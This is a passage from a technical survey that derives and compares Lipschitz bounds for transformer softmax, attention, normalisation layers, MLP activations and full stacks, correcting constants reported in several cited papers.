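Many derivations treat softmax as a separate step with its own Lipschitz constant. If $p=(p_1,\dots,p_n)$ is the vector of weights in one row, the Jacobian of softmax there is $M(p)=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. In row $i$, the diagonal entry is $p_i(1-p_i)$ and the others are $-p_ip_j$, so the absolute values add up to

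$$p_i(1-p_i)+p_i\sum_{j\ne i}p_j=2p_i(1-p_i)\le\tfrac12 .$$

A matrix's $\ell_\infty$ operator norm is its largest such row sum, and its $\ell_1$ operator norm is its largest such column sum. Because $M(p)$ is symmetric, both are at most $1/2$. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* then uses the inequality $\|M\|_p\le\|M\|_1^{1/p}\|M\|_\infty^{1-1/p}$ to extend the bound to every $\ell_p$ norm in between, including the Euclidean one.

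The paper lists nine earlier works that assume a constant of 1. Their results remain true, but the part that depends on softmax is twice as large as it need be. It also notes that Xu and colleagues reported 1/4 in 2022. That value is too small, as two equally weighted keys show:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&-\tfrac14\\-\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix},\qquad M\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

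The matrix has an eigenvalue of $1/2$. Raising one score by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 moves the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to about 0.55 and 0.45, so the weights change by just under $1/2$ as much as the scores. Every entry of $M$ is at most $1/4$ in absolute value, so $1/4$ is a correct constant when the change in the scores is measured in the $\ell_1$ norm and the change in the weights by its largest entry. Any bound that uses $1/4$ as the Euclidean constant is unproven and may be false.

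With more than two keys, the Euclidean norm gets arbitrarily close to $1/2$ but never reaches it, because softmax cannot give the remaining keys a weight of exactly zero. For most rows of attention weights it is far smaller. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, prove that if $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest weights, then

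$$p_{(2)}\le\|M(p)\|_2\le p_{(1)}\big(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)}\big).$$

The upper bound is 0.5 for two equal weights, 0.01 for a hundred equal weights, and 0.029 for weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. On attention weights from ViT-L, an image model, it exceeded the true norm by 3.5 per cent on average, while the row-sum bound $2p_{(1)}(1-p_{(1)})$ exceeded the true norm by 85 per cent.

### A bound on a ball of tokens

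Let every token have length at most $R$, and write $a=\|A\|_2R^2$, which is the largest absolute value a score can take. We can bound the Jacobian's Frobenius norm by bounding the norm of each of its three terms and adding the results.

The squared length of an average is at most the average of the squared lengths, so $|\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\delta_j|^2\le\sum_j\alpha_{ij}|\delta_j|^2$. Summing over positions $i$ bounds the squared norm of the value term by $\sum_j c_j|\delta_j|^2$, where $c_j=\sum_i\alpha_{ij}$ is the total attention that token $j$ receives. If $c$ is the largest of these totals, the norm of the value term is at most $\sqrt c\,\|\delta\|_F$.

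The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the key term at position $i$ by

$$|Ax_i|\;\Big(\sum_j\alpha_{ij}|x_j-m_i|^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big(\sum_j\alpha_{ij}|\delta_j|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Here $|Ax_i|\le\|A\|_2R$, and the middle factor is at most $R$ because the weighted variance equals $\sum_j\alpha_{ij}|x_j|^2-|m_i|^2$. The last factor is the one just summed, so the key term is at most $\sqrt c\,a\,\|\delta\|_F$. The query term is at most $a\,\|\delta\|_F$, since the same variance bounds $\|C_i\|_2$ by $R^2$. Therefore

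$$\|J\|\le\|W_V\|_2\big[\sqrt c\,(1+a)+a\big]\le\|W_V\|_2\big[\sqrt n\,(1+a)+a\big],$$

where the second step holds because $n$ positions have a total attention of $n$ to give. The product of token balls is convex, so this is also a Lipschitz bound on it.

In the same notation, the theorem of Castin and colleagues reads, as printed,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f;B_R^n)\le\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|_2\Big(\|A\|_2^2R^4(4n+1)+n\Big)^{1/2},$$

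where $B_R^n$ is the product of $n$ token balls of radius $R$. The factor $\|W_V\|_2$ is the most by which the value matrix can stretch the average. $\|A\|_2^2R^4$ is $a^2$ and comes from the key and query terms, and the final $n$ comes from the value term. The $\sqrt3$ arises because the proof combines the three terms with $(p+q+r)^2\le3(p^2+q^2+r^2)$ instead of adding them directly. The proof in their appendix actually arrives at $n+1$ where the theorem has $4n+1$, and their theorem for masked attention prints $n+1$. The printed bound is thus true, but up to about twice as large as what they prove.

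For a numerical example, let the model width be 768 and let normalisation give tokens of length up to $R=\sqrt{768}\approx27.7$. The query, key and value matrices of the head each have spectral norm 1 and $d_k=64$, with $\|A\|_2=1/8$. Then $a=96$. For 1,024 tokens:

| Source of the number | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|
| Castin and colleagues, theorem as printed | at most 10,643 |
| Yudin and colleagues, bound on the same ball | at most 6,176 |
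| Castin and colleagues, as their proof gives it | at most 5,324 |
| The three terms added directly | at most 3,200 |
| An explicit input, for one choice of weights (below) | at least 1,534 |

The second row is the bound $\|W_V\|_2\sqrt n\,(1+2a)$, which Yudin and colleagues present as an improvement on the theorem of Castin and colleagues. It is smaller than the printed version of that theorem, but larger than the version with $n+1$ whenever $a$ and $n$ are both large.

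It also follows from a simpler bound in the other common norm. If no token moves by more than 1, then at every position the value term is at most 1 and the key and query terms are at most $a$ each. In the largest token norm, attention therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most

$$\|W_V\|_2\,(1+2a),$$

with no dependence on $n$. In the example this is 193, and converting it to the Frobenius norm multiplies it by 32, which gives the 6,176 in the table. An argument that can work with the largest token norm from start to finish should do so.

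### How the constant grows with sequence length

The factor $\sqrt c$ in the derivation suggests where the worst inputs are: one token has to receive attention from nearly all positions. Castin and colleagues construct such inputs. Suppose $W_V$ is the identity and $A$ has an eigenvalue $-\gamma<0$ with unit eigenvector $u$. They place one token at $Ru$ and the other $n-1$ at $-Ru$. Each of these $n-1$ tokens gives the lone token a weight of

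$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-2\gamma R^2}} .$$

As long as this weight is close to 1, a small move of the lone token along $u$ moves $n-1$ outputs by at least about the same amount, so the local Lipschitz constant is at least about $\sqrt{n-1}$. For a positive eigenvalue, they put the other tokens at $Ru/2$, which makes the exponent an eighth as large. In pretrained BERT and GPT-2 on real text, they found that $\gamma R^2$, half of the $2\gamma R^2$ in the formula above, was between about 100 and 1,000, so no realistic sequence is long enough to pull the weight away from 1.

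These inputs establish the bound's $\sqrt n$ rate but not its size. In the numerical example they give about 32, against an upper bound of 3,200, because the key term vanishes when attention rests on a single token. For some weights, the bound does need the factor of $a$ that these inputs miss. Suppose $A$ rotates a plane by a quarter-turn and scales it by $1/8$, and $W_V$ leaves that plane unchanged. Suppose also that 1,023 tokens sit at one point in the plane, at distance $R$ from the origin, and the remaining token sits almost opposite, at an angle where its score is higher than theirs by $\ln 1023\approx6.93$. Each of the 1,023 tokens then gives the lone token exactly half of its attention. If the lone token moves by a small $h$ at right angles to the others, its score changes by $\|A\|_2Rh=3.46h$ and its attention weight by a quarter of that, $0.87h$. The two groups are 55.4 apart, so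 each of the 1,023 outputs moves by $48h$, and together they move by about $1{,}534h$. For this head, the Lipschitz constant on the ball lies between 1,534 and 3,200.

In the same paper, Castin and colleagues also show that if one fixes almost any arrangement of tokens and scales it up, the local Lipschitz constant is eventually at most about $\|W_V\|_2\sqrt n$, without the factor $R^2$. This does not bound the constant on a ball of given radius, because the scaling required depends on the arrangement. At the input above, the constant exceeds $\sqrt n$ by a factor of 48 because the input's angle is matched to $R$.

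The local Lipschitz constant grows more slowly on ordinary text. The $n^{1/4}$ rate mentioned earlier comes from passages of *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news items, with ten passages for each even length from 2 to 100 tokens. It held in attention layers of two versions of BERT and in a randomly initialised GPT-2, but not in pretrained GPT-2. Over this range $n^{1/4}$ increases by a factor of 2.7 and $\sqrt n$ by a factor of 7.1, so the data distinguish the two rates but provide little evidence about contexts of thousands of tokens. At the lower extreme, a sequence of identical tokens has a local Lipschitz constant of $\|W_V\|_2$ at any length.

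The growth has to stop eventually if $R$ stays fixed. All scores lie between $-a$ and $a$, so no weight can exceed $e^{2a}/n$, and no token can receive more than $e^{2a}$ in total. Inserting $c\le e^{2a}$ into the bound derived above gives

$$\|J\|\le\|W_V\|_2\big[(1+a)e^{a}+a\big]$$

for every sequence length. Castin and colleagues state a larger bound of this kind, $\|W_V\|_2(1+3a)e^{2a}$, which they obtain by treating the sequence as a probability distribution over tokens. For $a=1$ the two bounds are 6.4 and 29.6. For $a=96$ the limit on $c$ is about $10^{83}$, so it has no practical effect. An exponential cannot be avoided, however: when $n$ is near $e^{2\gamma R^2}$, their two-cluster inputs reach a constant of about $\tfrac12\gamma R^2e^{\gamma R^2}$.

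The same dilution limits the effect of a single token in a very long sequence. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, prove that if $\epsilon>0$ in the normalisation, flipping one bit of an $N$-bit input changes the last position's final vector by at most $C/N$. They conclude that such a transformer cannot recognise any non-constant Boolean function by a fixed margin once the input is long enough. The constant $C$ does not depend on $N$ but can be enormous, for the reason just given.

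### Attention with a causal mask

A causal mask only sets some weights to zero, so the derivation on the ball still gives the bound $\|W_V\|_2[\sqrt n\,(1+a)+a]$. The bounds without $n$ need more care, because every position can attend to the first token, and early positions can attend to few others.

Castin and colleagues claim that the bound $\|W_V\|_2(1+3a)e^{2a}$ also holds for masked attention. A head with $A=0$ and $W_V=I$, for which the bound is 1, is a counterexample. On two scalar tokens the head computes $(x_1,x_2)\mapsto\big(x_1,\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)\big)$, so moving the tokens by 4 and 1 moves the outputs by 4 and 2.5. The input change has length 4.12 and the output change has length 4.72, a ratio of 1.14. For longer sequences, the Lipschitz constant of this running average rises towards 2.

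A bound without $n$ does exist. Position $i$ sees $i$ tokens, so its weights are at most $e^{2a}/i$, and its weighted sums are at most $e^{2a}$ times a running average. Hardy's inequality says that taking running averages at most doubles the Euclidean length of a sequence. With $|x_j-m_i|\le2R$ for the key term, this leads to

$$\|J\|\le\|W_V\|_2\big[2(1+2a)e^{2a}+a\big].$$

For realistic $a$, this bound is as useless as its unmasked counterpart. For a masked head, it is better to use the $\sqrt n$ version or the largest token norm, where $\|W_V\|_2(1+2a)$ remains valid.

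### Using the attention weights at one input

All the bounds on a ball allow for the worst possible attention pattern. If the input is known, so are its attention weights, and Yudin and colleagues use them to bound the Jacobian at that input:

$$\|J(X)\|_2\le\|W_V\|_2\Big(\|P\|_2+2\,\|X\|_2^2\,\|A\|_2\,\max_i\|M(p_i)\|_2\Big).$$

$P$ is the $n\times n$ matrix of attention weights, $p_i$ is its $i$th row, and $\|X\|_2$ is the spectral norm of the matrix whose rows are the tokens. The value term contributes $\|P\|_2$, and the key and query terms each contribute one copy of the rest of the bound. In each copy, a change in the tokens changes the scores by at most $\|X\|_2\|A\|_2$ times the size of that change. The softmax Jacobian maps the change in the scores to a change in the weights, and multiplying by the tokens maps that to a change in the output, which adds another factor of $\|X\|_2$.

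The softmax factor is small for rows that are nearly uniform and for rows that concentrate on one token. The norm $\|P\|_2$ is 1 when all attention is uniform and $\sqrt n$ when every position attends only to the same token. So a head where one token receives almost all the attention has a small softmax part and a large value part.

How the bound compares with a bound on the ball depends on $\|X\|_2^2$, which ranges from about $R^2$ to $nR^2$ for tokens of length $R$. For 196 random tokens in 1,024 dimensions, it is about $2.1R^2$. If no row also has a softmax norm above 0.03, the second part of the bound is $0.12a$, compared with $15a$ for the same part of the ball bound. In the explicit input constructed above, nearly all tokens coincide and attention splits evenly. There $\|X\|_2^2$ is about $nR^2$ and the formula gives about 49,000, roughly 15 times the bound for the whole ball. Both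 bounds are valid, so one can always take the smaller.

Yudin and colleagues ran 5,000 ImageNet images through ViT-L, with 196 tokens per image. They report that their bound was lower than the earlier ones in every layer and head, by "a considerable margin". The earlier bounds included the theorem of Castin and colleagues as printed, so part of that margin comes from the $4n+1$. Taking the maximum over rows is also a weakness for other uses, because a single position that splits its attention evenly between two tokens raises the softmax factor to nearly $1/2$ for the whole head, and a long text has many positions where this can happen.

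### From one input to a region

Yudin and colleagues' formula bounds the Jacobian only at $X$. They remark that a bound in a neighbourhood follows because softmax is continuous. This is true if the bound is loosened slightly, but continuity does not determine the neighbourhood's radius. Bounding the Jacobian over a specified convex set requires replacing $\|P\|_2$, $\|X\|_2$ and the softmax norms with upper limits that hold throughout the set.

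Suppose each token may move by at most $r$ from its position in a given input, where no token is longer than $R$. Then $\|X\|_2$ grows by at most $\sqrt n\,r$. Each score changes by at most

$$\eta=\|A\|_2\,(2Rr+r^2),$$

so the ratio of two weights in the same row changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$. From this one can limit the weights, and from the weights the softmax norm. The total attention $c$ that a token can receive limits the remaining quantity, since $\|P\|_2\le\sqrt c$.

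These limits loosen quickly as tokens are allowed to move further. Take the earlier example, with $\|A\|_2=1/8$ and $R=27.7$, and a row whose leading weight is 0.98. At the input, the row-sum bound on its softmax norm is 0.039. If every token may move by 0.1, which is 0.4 per cent of its length, then $e^{2\eta}$ is 4.0, the leading weight can fall to 0.92, and the bound rises to 0.14. If every token may move by 0.5, the factor is about 1,100, so the guaranteed leading weight is only 0.04 and the bound is no better than the universal $1/2$. A verifier that tracks the range of each individual score can improve on this worst-case estimate, but it has to solve the same problem.

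### From one head to several

The rule given earlier multiplies each head's bound by the norm of that head's output matrix $W_O^{(h)}$ and adds the results. Multiplying $W_O^{(h)}$ and $W_V^{(h)}$ before taking the norm can tighten this bound. $W_V^{(h)}$ is the leftmost factor in all three terms of the head's Jacobian, so each head's bound can use $\|W_O^{(h)}W_V^{(h)}\|_2$, which is never larger than the product of the two separate norms.

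One can also treat the layer as a single matrix $W_O$ applied to the heads' concatenated outputs. The squared length of the concatenated change is the sum of the heads' squared changes, as Yudin and colleagues use in their step to several heads, so if $L_h$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of head $h$, then

$$\mathrm{Lip}(\text{all heads})\le\|W_O\|_2\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}L_h^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

If twelve heads each have the bound of 3,200 from the example and an output matrix of norm 1, the addition rule gives 38,400. The concatenation rule gives 11,085 if the full matrix $W_O$ also has norm 1. If all twelve output matrices are identical, $\|W_O\|_2=\sqrt{12}$ and both rules give 38,400. When the heads are unequal, either rule can give the smaller bound, and both take little computation. Neither accounts for the fact that different heads usually reach their worst case at different inputs and in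 different directions. Castin and colleagues leave a finer estimate for several heads to future work.

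## Bounding normalisation, the MLP and a whole stack

### The Jacobian of LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Subtracting the mean in LayerNorm multiplies $x$ by the projection $P=I-\frac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the all-ones vector, and gives the centred token $x_c=Px$. The divisor is $s=\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$ with $\sigma^2=|x_c|^2/d$. The gradient of $s$ is $x_c/(ds)$, so the quotient rule gives

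$$J_{\mathrm{LN}}(x)=\frac1s\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\Big(P-\frac{x_cx_c^\top}{d\,s^2}\Big).$$

*KiteNorm* (2026) derives this step by step with $\epsilon$ left out, and *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) keeps $\epsilon$.

The matrix in brackets is symmetric, so its norm follows from how it acts in three kinds of direction. It sends $\mathbf 1$ to zero, because adding the same number to every entry doesn't change the output. It multiplies $x_c$ by $1-\sigma^2/s^2=\epsilon/s^2$, which is tiny for ordinary tokens because rescaling a token barely changes its normalised form. Any vector perpendicular to both stays as it is. Such vectors exist when $d\ge3$, so the norm of the bracket is exactly 1 and

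$$\|J_{\mathrm{LN}}(x)\|_2\le\frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},$$

with equality if all gains $\gamma_i$ have the same absolute value.

The same argument gives the same bound for RMSNorm, with $P$ replaced by the identity, $x_c$ by $x$ and $\sigma^2$ by $|x|^2/d$. *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025) writes out the entries of this Jacobian and bounds its spectral norm by its Frobenius norm. This shows that the Lipschitz constant is finite, but the Frobenius norm is about $\sqrt d$ times the spectral norm, or about 27.7 times for $d=768$.

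The Lipschitz constant of normalisation depends on where $\epsilon$ is added. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) adds it to the sum of squares instead of the mean of squares, and gets a constant of $\sqrt d/\sqrt\epsilon$ times the largest gain. For $d=768$, $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ and unit gain, this is 8,764, compared with 316 when $\epsilon$ is added to the mean, so bounding a real model requires checking which version its code uses.

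The Lipschitz constant also depends on the choice of norm. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* proves that LayerNorm is Lipschitz in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with a bound it describes as loose. Even the exact constant can be larger in this norm than in the Euclidean norm. If half of a token's variance comes from one entry, the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the Jacobian is about $\sqrt d/2$ times its spectral norm.

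### Why the bound needs a floor on the variance

With unit gain and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, the bound over all inputs is $1/\sqrt\epsilon\approx316$, as for RMSNorm, and the LayerNorm Jacobian reaches it at every token whose entries are all equal. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the example $[100,100,100]$, a long vector with no spread. If its first entry rises by 0.001, the normalised vector moves by 0.255, which is 255 times as far. The sensitivity of LayerNorm therefore depends on the spread of a token's entries, not their size.

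On tokens with variance at least 0.25, the norm of the Jacobian is at most $1/\sqrt{0.25+10^{-5}}$, just under 2. These tokens do not form a convex set, so the mean value inequality doesn't turn this into a Lipschitz bound. A direct comparison does. Two vectors with lengths $a,b$ and directions $\hat u,\hat v$ satisfy

$$|a\hat u-b\hat v|^2=(a-b)^2+ab\,|\hat u-\hat v|^2 .$$

Centring never increases a distance. LayerNorm with unit gain then keeps the direction of the centred vector and changes its length from $a$ to $h(a)=a/\sqrt{a^2/d+\epsilon}$. Let $s_0=\sqrt{0.25+\epsilon}$. For tokens in the set, $h(a)\le a/s_0$ and the slope of $h$ is at most $1/s_0$. Both terms on the right therefore grow by a factor of at most $1/s_0^2$, so LayerNorm has a Lipschitz constant below 2 on the whole non-convex set.

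LayerNorm treats each token separately, so its Jacobian over a sequence is block diagonal. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* notes that the spectral norm of this Jacobian is the largest norm of any block. A single token with low variance therefore sets the constant for the whole sequence, so the bound must use the smallest token variance rather than the average.

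Bounds based on recorded variances hold only for the recorded tokens. A token deep in the stack is the sum of an embedding and the outputs of all earlier sublayers, so a proof for other tokens has to rule out that these nearly cancel. Suppose a centred token has length 20 and the attention sublayer can add any vector of length up to 27.7. From these two numbers alone, we can't rule out that the sum has zero variance, so the only bound left is the constant 316.

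As with RMSNorm, restricting the bound to a small region around a prompt avoids this problem. If a token moves by $r$, its standard deviation $|Px|/\sqrt d$ changes by at most $r/\sqrt d$. A 768-dimensional token with standard deviation 0.6 can therefore move by up to 2.77 in any direction without its variance falling below 0.25.

### The MLP and the slope of its activation

The Jacobian of the plain MLP is $W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(\varphi'(h))\,W_1$, where $h=W_1u+b_1$. The diagonal matrix has norm at most $L_\varphi$, the largest absolute slope of the activation, so

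$$\mathrm{Lip}(\mathrm{MLP})\le\|W_2\|_2\,L_\varphi\,\|W_1\|_2 .$$

The biases drop out, and the bound holds for all inputs. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) states the bound as a theorem and notes that it needs no normalisation.

ReLU has $L_\varphi=1$. GELU, the activation in GPT-2 and BERT, is $t\,\Phi(t)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and $\phi$ is its density. Its slope, $\Phi(t)+t\phi(t)$, has derivative $\phi(t)(2-t^2)$, so the slope is largest at $t=\sqrt2$, where *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* gives it as 1.128904145.

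Several papers use a smaller number. *LAWS* (Magarshak, 2026) proposes to answer repeated queries from a cache of approximations that take little compute, and to certify them with a Lipschitz constant computed from the model's weights. It puts GELU's largest slope at 1.083, near $t=1.1$, and then uses 1.1. But the slope is 1.083 at $t=1$ and already 1.104 at $t=1.1$. Between $t=1.4$ and $t=1.5$, GELU rises by 0.1128, an average slope of 1.128, so the constant 1.1 fails for an MLP with one hidden unit and both weights equal to 1. The error is 2.6 per cent for one MLP, and over twelve MLPs it can make the final bound too small by a factor of up to 1.37.

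*CertViT* (2023) reads 1.12 off a graph, which is also too low. *LipsFormer* (2023) lists 1.0998, which is correct for the approximation $t\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(1.702t)$ but not for exact GELU. *Aggregation Buffer* (2025) computes 1.129 and rounds up to 1.13. Rounding up is safer, partly because GPT-2's code uses a tanh approximation of GELU whose largest slope is about 1.1290, slightly above the value for the exact function.

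Newhouse and colleagues divide GELU by 1.1289 to make it 1-Lipschitz, which leaves its Lipschitz constant four parts in a million above 1. Their formula for the MLP's Lipschitz bound then divides by 1.1289 again, so when both weight norms are 1 it gives 0.886 instead of the correct bound of 1. Each sublayer in their architecture has a weight of only 1/24 in the residual sum, so with weight norms of 1 the error makes the bound for twelve MLPs about 6 per cent too small.

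Gated MLPs behave differently. As *Hista and Numca* (2026) notes, the Jacobian of SwiGLU is unbounded over all inputs but bounded on any compact set. The reason is the product of two terms that both grow with the input. Write $g=W_{\text{gate}}u$ and $v=W_{\text{up}}u$. The product rule gives

$$J=W_{\text{down}}\Big[\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}'(g)\odot v\big)W_{\text{gate}}+\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\big)W_{\text{up}}\Big].$$

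If $|u|\le R$, the entries of $v$ are at most $\|W_{\text{up}}\|_2R$ in absolute value. Since $|\mathrm{SiLU}(t)|\le|t|$, those of $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ are at most $\|W_{\text{gate}}\|_2R$. The slope of SiLU never exceeds 1.0999, and therefore

$$\|J\|_2\le2.1\,\|W_{\text{down}}\|_2\|W_{\text{gate}}\|_2\|W_{\text{up}}\|_2\,R .$$

After RMSNorm with unit gain and $d=768$, three matrices of spectral norm 1 give a bound of 58. This bound can be tightened because each entry of $v$ and $g$ depends on the length of a single row of $W_{\text{up}}$ or $W_{\text{gate}}$, which is often much smaller than the matrix's spectral norm. If every row of both matrices has length 1/2, the bound falls to 29.

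A correct Lipschitz constant for a gate can still be larger than necessary. For the older gate $x_1\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x_2)$ with both inputs at most $K$ in absolute value, *Length independent generalization bounds for deep SSM architectures via Rademacher contraction* (2024) proves a constant of $\sqrt2(K+1)$. The proof treats the sigmoid as 1-Lipschitz, but the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the gradient of the gate has norm at most $\sqrt{1+K^2/16}$. At $K=10$, the paper's constant is 15.6 and the gradient bound is 2.7.

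| Operation | Constant to use | Holds for |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | $\max_i\lvert\gamma_i\rvert/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ | all tokens |
| LayerNorm | $\max_i\lvert\gamma_i\rvert/\sqrt{v+\epsilon}$ | tokens with variance at least $v$ |
| RMSNorm | the same two, with mean square in place of variance | as above |
| ReLU, tanh | 1 | all inputs |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 | all inputs |
| SiLU | 1.10 | all inputs |
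| GELU, exact or with tanh | 1.13 | all inputs |
| SwiGLU with its matrices | $2.1\,\lVert W_{\text{down}}\rVert_2\lVert W_{\text{gate}}\rVert_2\lVert W_{\text{up}}\rVert_2R$ | inputs of length at most $R$ |

### Combining the constants

The composition and sum rules introduced earlier, which *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves in a few lines, are enough to bound a whole block. Parallel heads add their constants, and a residual connection turns a constant $L$ into $1+L$. Let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be the constants of the two normalisations, and $L_{\text{attn}}$ and $L_{\text{mlp}}$ the constants of attention and the MLP on normalised inputs. A pre-normalisation block then satisfies

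$$\mathrm{Lip}(\text{block})\le(1+L_{\text{attn}}N_1)(1+L_{\text{mlp}}N_2).$$

Some models, such as GPT-J, apply attention and the MLP to the same normalised input and add both outputs to the residual stream. The bound for this kind of block is $1+(L_{\text{attn}}+L_{\text{mlp}})N$. If each sublayer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, including normalisation, the bound is 5, compared with 9 for a sequential block.

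In a post-normalisation block, each residual step has the bound $N(1+L)$ instead of $1+LN$, so a normalisation constant below 1 also shrinks the residual path. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* notes that a small product of the normalisation constants controls only one term of the full Jacobian, and so does not prove that a post-normalisation stack contracts when its tokens have high variance.

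Now take twelve pre-normalisation blocks in which every sublayer, normalisation included, has a constant of 2. Each of the 24 residual steps has a constant of at most 3, and the stack's bound is

$$3^{24}=282{,}429{,}536{,}481\approx2.8\times10^{11}.$$

In the earlier margin check, a margin of 1.5 with $L=5$ gave a safe radius of 0.3. With this $L$ the radius is $5\times10^{-12}$.

The stack's bound is extremely sensitive to the sublayers' constants. It is 17 million when each constant is 1, and falls below 10 only once each is down to about 0.1. If the MLP and attention have constants of 1 and no variance floor is available, each sublayer's constant is 316 and the product is about $10^{60}$. A proved standard deviation of at least 10 at every normalisation reduces the bound to $1.1^{24}\approx9.8$, because it lowers all 24 factors in the product. Standard deviations that large can occur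 in pre-normalisation models, whose hidden vectors tend to grow with depth.

### Why products are loose

A layer's constant describes only the direction it stretches most, as *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) explains. Two layers reach the product of their constants only if the first sends its most stretched direction to the direction the second stretches most. For example, the linear maps $\mathrm{diag}(2,\tfrac12)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12,2)$ both have norm 2, but their composition is the identity. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) calls this the problem of misalignment.

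Residual connections don't remove the effect. Suppose that near some input the 24 sublayers of the example act linearly on a token, with Jacobians $2u_\ell w_\ell^\top$ for unit vectors $u_\ell$ and $w_\ell$. If all these vectors are equal, every residual step triples the component along that direction, and the stack's Jacobian has norm exactly $3^{24}$. If the 48 vectors are instead perpendicular to one another, no sublayer responds to what an earlier one added, so the cross terms vanish and the stack's Jacobian is $I+2\sum_\ell u_\ell w_\ell^\top$, with norm $1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$. The sublayer constants are 2 in both cases, so any rule that uses only these constants gives both stacks the same bound.

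*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) estimates the typical gap for networks without residual connections. It assumes that each weight matrix stretches one direction far more than any other, and that these directions are random and independent from layer to layer. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. A ReLU layer can increase their overlap by zeroing the coordinates where their signs disagree, but only to about $1/\pi$. Each activation layer therefore makes the true constant about $\pi$ times smaller relative to the product, or about 100 times smaller in total for five weight matrices. The paper cautions that the directions in a trained network are not independent and that one direction may not dominate, so this figure cannot be used to correct a bound.

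The second source of looseness is that the worst cases may occur at different inputs. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) writes the product bound as

$$C\le\prod_\ell\sup_{x^{(\ell-1)}}\|\nabla f^{(\ell)}(x^{(\ell-1)})\| ,$$

where each supremum ranges over the inputs of its own layer. The true constant comes from a single input to the whole network, which fixes the inputs of all later layers.

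A network with two hidden ReLU units shows the difference. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=|x|$ has Lipschitz constant 1, but its two weight matrices each have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. A slope of 2 would require both units to contribute at once, with activation slopes of opposite sign, but at most one unit is active at any input. With the absolute value as the activation, the same weights compute $2|x|$, and the product bound is exact. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the product bound can be loose because it must hold for every 1-Lipschitz activation, and so does not use the fact that ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1.

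Normalisation followed by SwiGLU has a similar conflict. RMSNorm is most sensitive to tokens near zero, but it maps those tokens to short vectors, where SwiGLU has a small Jacobian. Let $\sigma$ now be the token's root mean square. With unit gain, the normalised token has length $\sqrt d\,\sigma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$, so the product of the two bounds at the same token is a constant times $\sqrt d\,\sigma/(\sigma^2+\epsilon)$. This is largest at $\sigma=\sqrt\epsilon$, where it is exactly half the product of the two separate maxima. If this factor of 2 applies to twelve MLPs whose constants are large, the bound for the stack falls by a factor of about 4,000.

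Verifiers that bound a network's operations one at a time have the same weakness. Ataei (2026) proves in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that, for the second-order part of a network's response, these verifiers add up the maximum of each operation, while the exact worst case is the maximum of the sum.

### Keeping each output inside the next input set

When a layer's Lipschitz constant holds only on a set, the product rule also requires the previous layer's outputs to lie in that set. Take $f(t)=10t$ and $g(t)=t^2$, whose Lipschitz constants on $[-1,1]$ are 10 and 2. Their product is 20, but $g(f(t))=100t^2$ has slope 200 at $t=1$, because $f$ sends 1 to 10, where $g$ has slope 20.

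For layers $f_1,\dots,f_N$ and sets $S_0,\dots,S_{N-1}$, the correct statement is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f_\ell;S_{\ell-1})\le L_\ell\ \text{ for all }\ell,\quad f_\ell(S_{\ell-1})\subseteq S_\ell\ \text{ for }\ell<N\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\mathrm{Lip}(f_N\circ\dots\circ f_1;S_0)\le\prod_{\ell=1}^{N}L_\ell .$$

If $L_\ell$ comes from a Jacobian bound and the mean value inequality, $S_{\ell-1}$ must also be convex. The image of a convex set is usually not convex, so a proof uses a convex set that contains it, such as a ball or a box.

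Without normalisation, these sets grow with depth. A ReLU layer whose weights have operator norm at most $K_W$ and whose bias has norm at most $K_b$ maps a ball of radius $r$ into one of radius $K_Wr+K_b$. *Length independent generalization bounds for deep SSM architectures via Rademacher contraction* proves this in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The token-norm bounds that Newhouse and colleagues compute for their unnormalised transformers grow similarly. Their most accurate model caps its weight norms at 16. If all of them are at the cap, the published formulas give a bound of about $10^{25}$ on the RMS norm at the top of the stack, while the largest single entry they observed on 393,000 tokens was 160. Since the attention constant grows with the square of this norm bound, the oversized sets account for much of the model's Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$.

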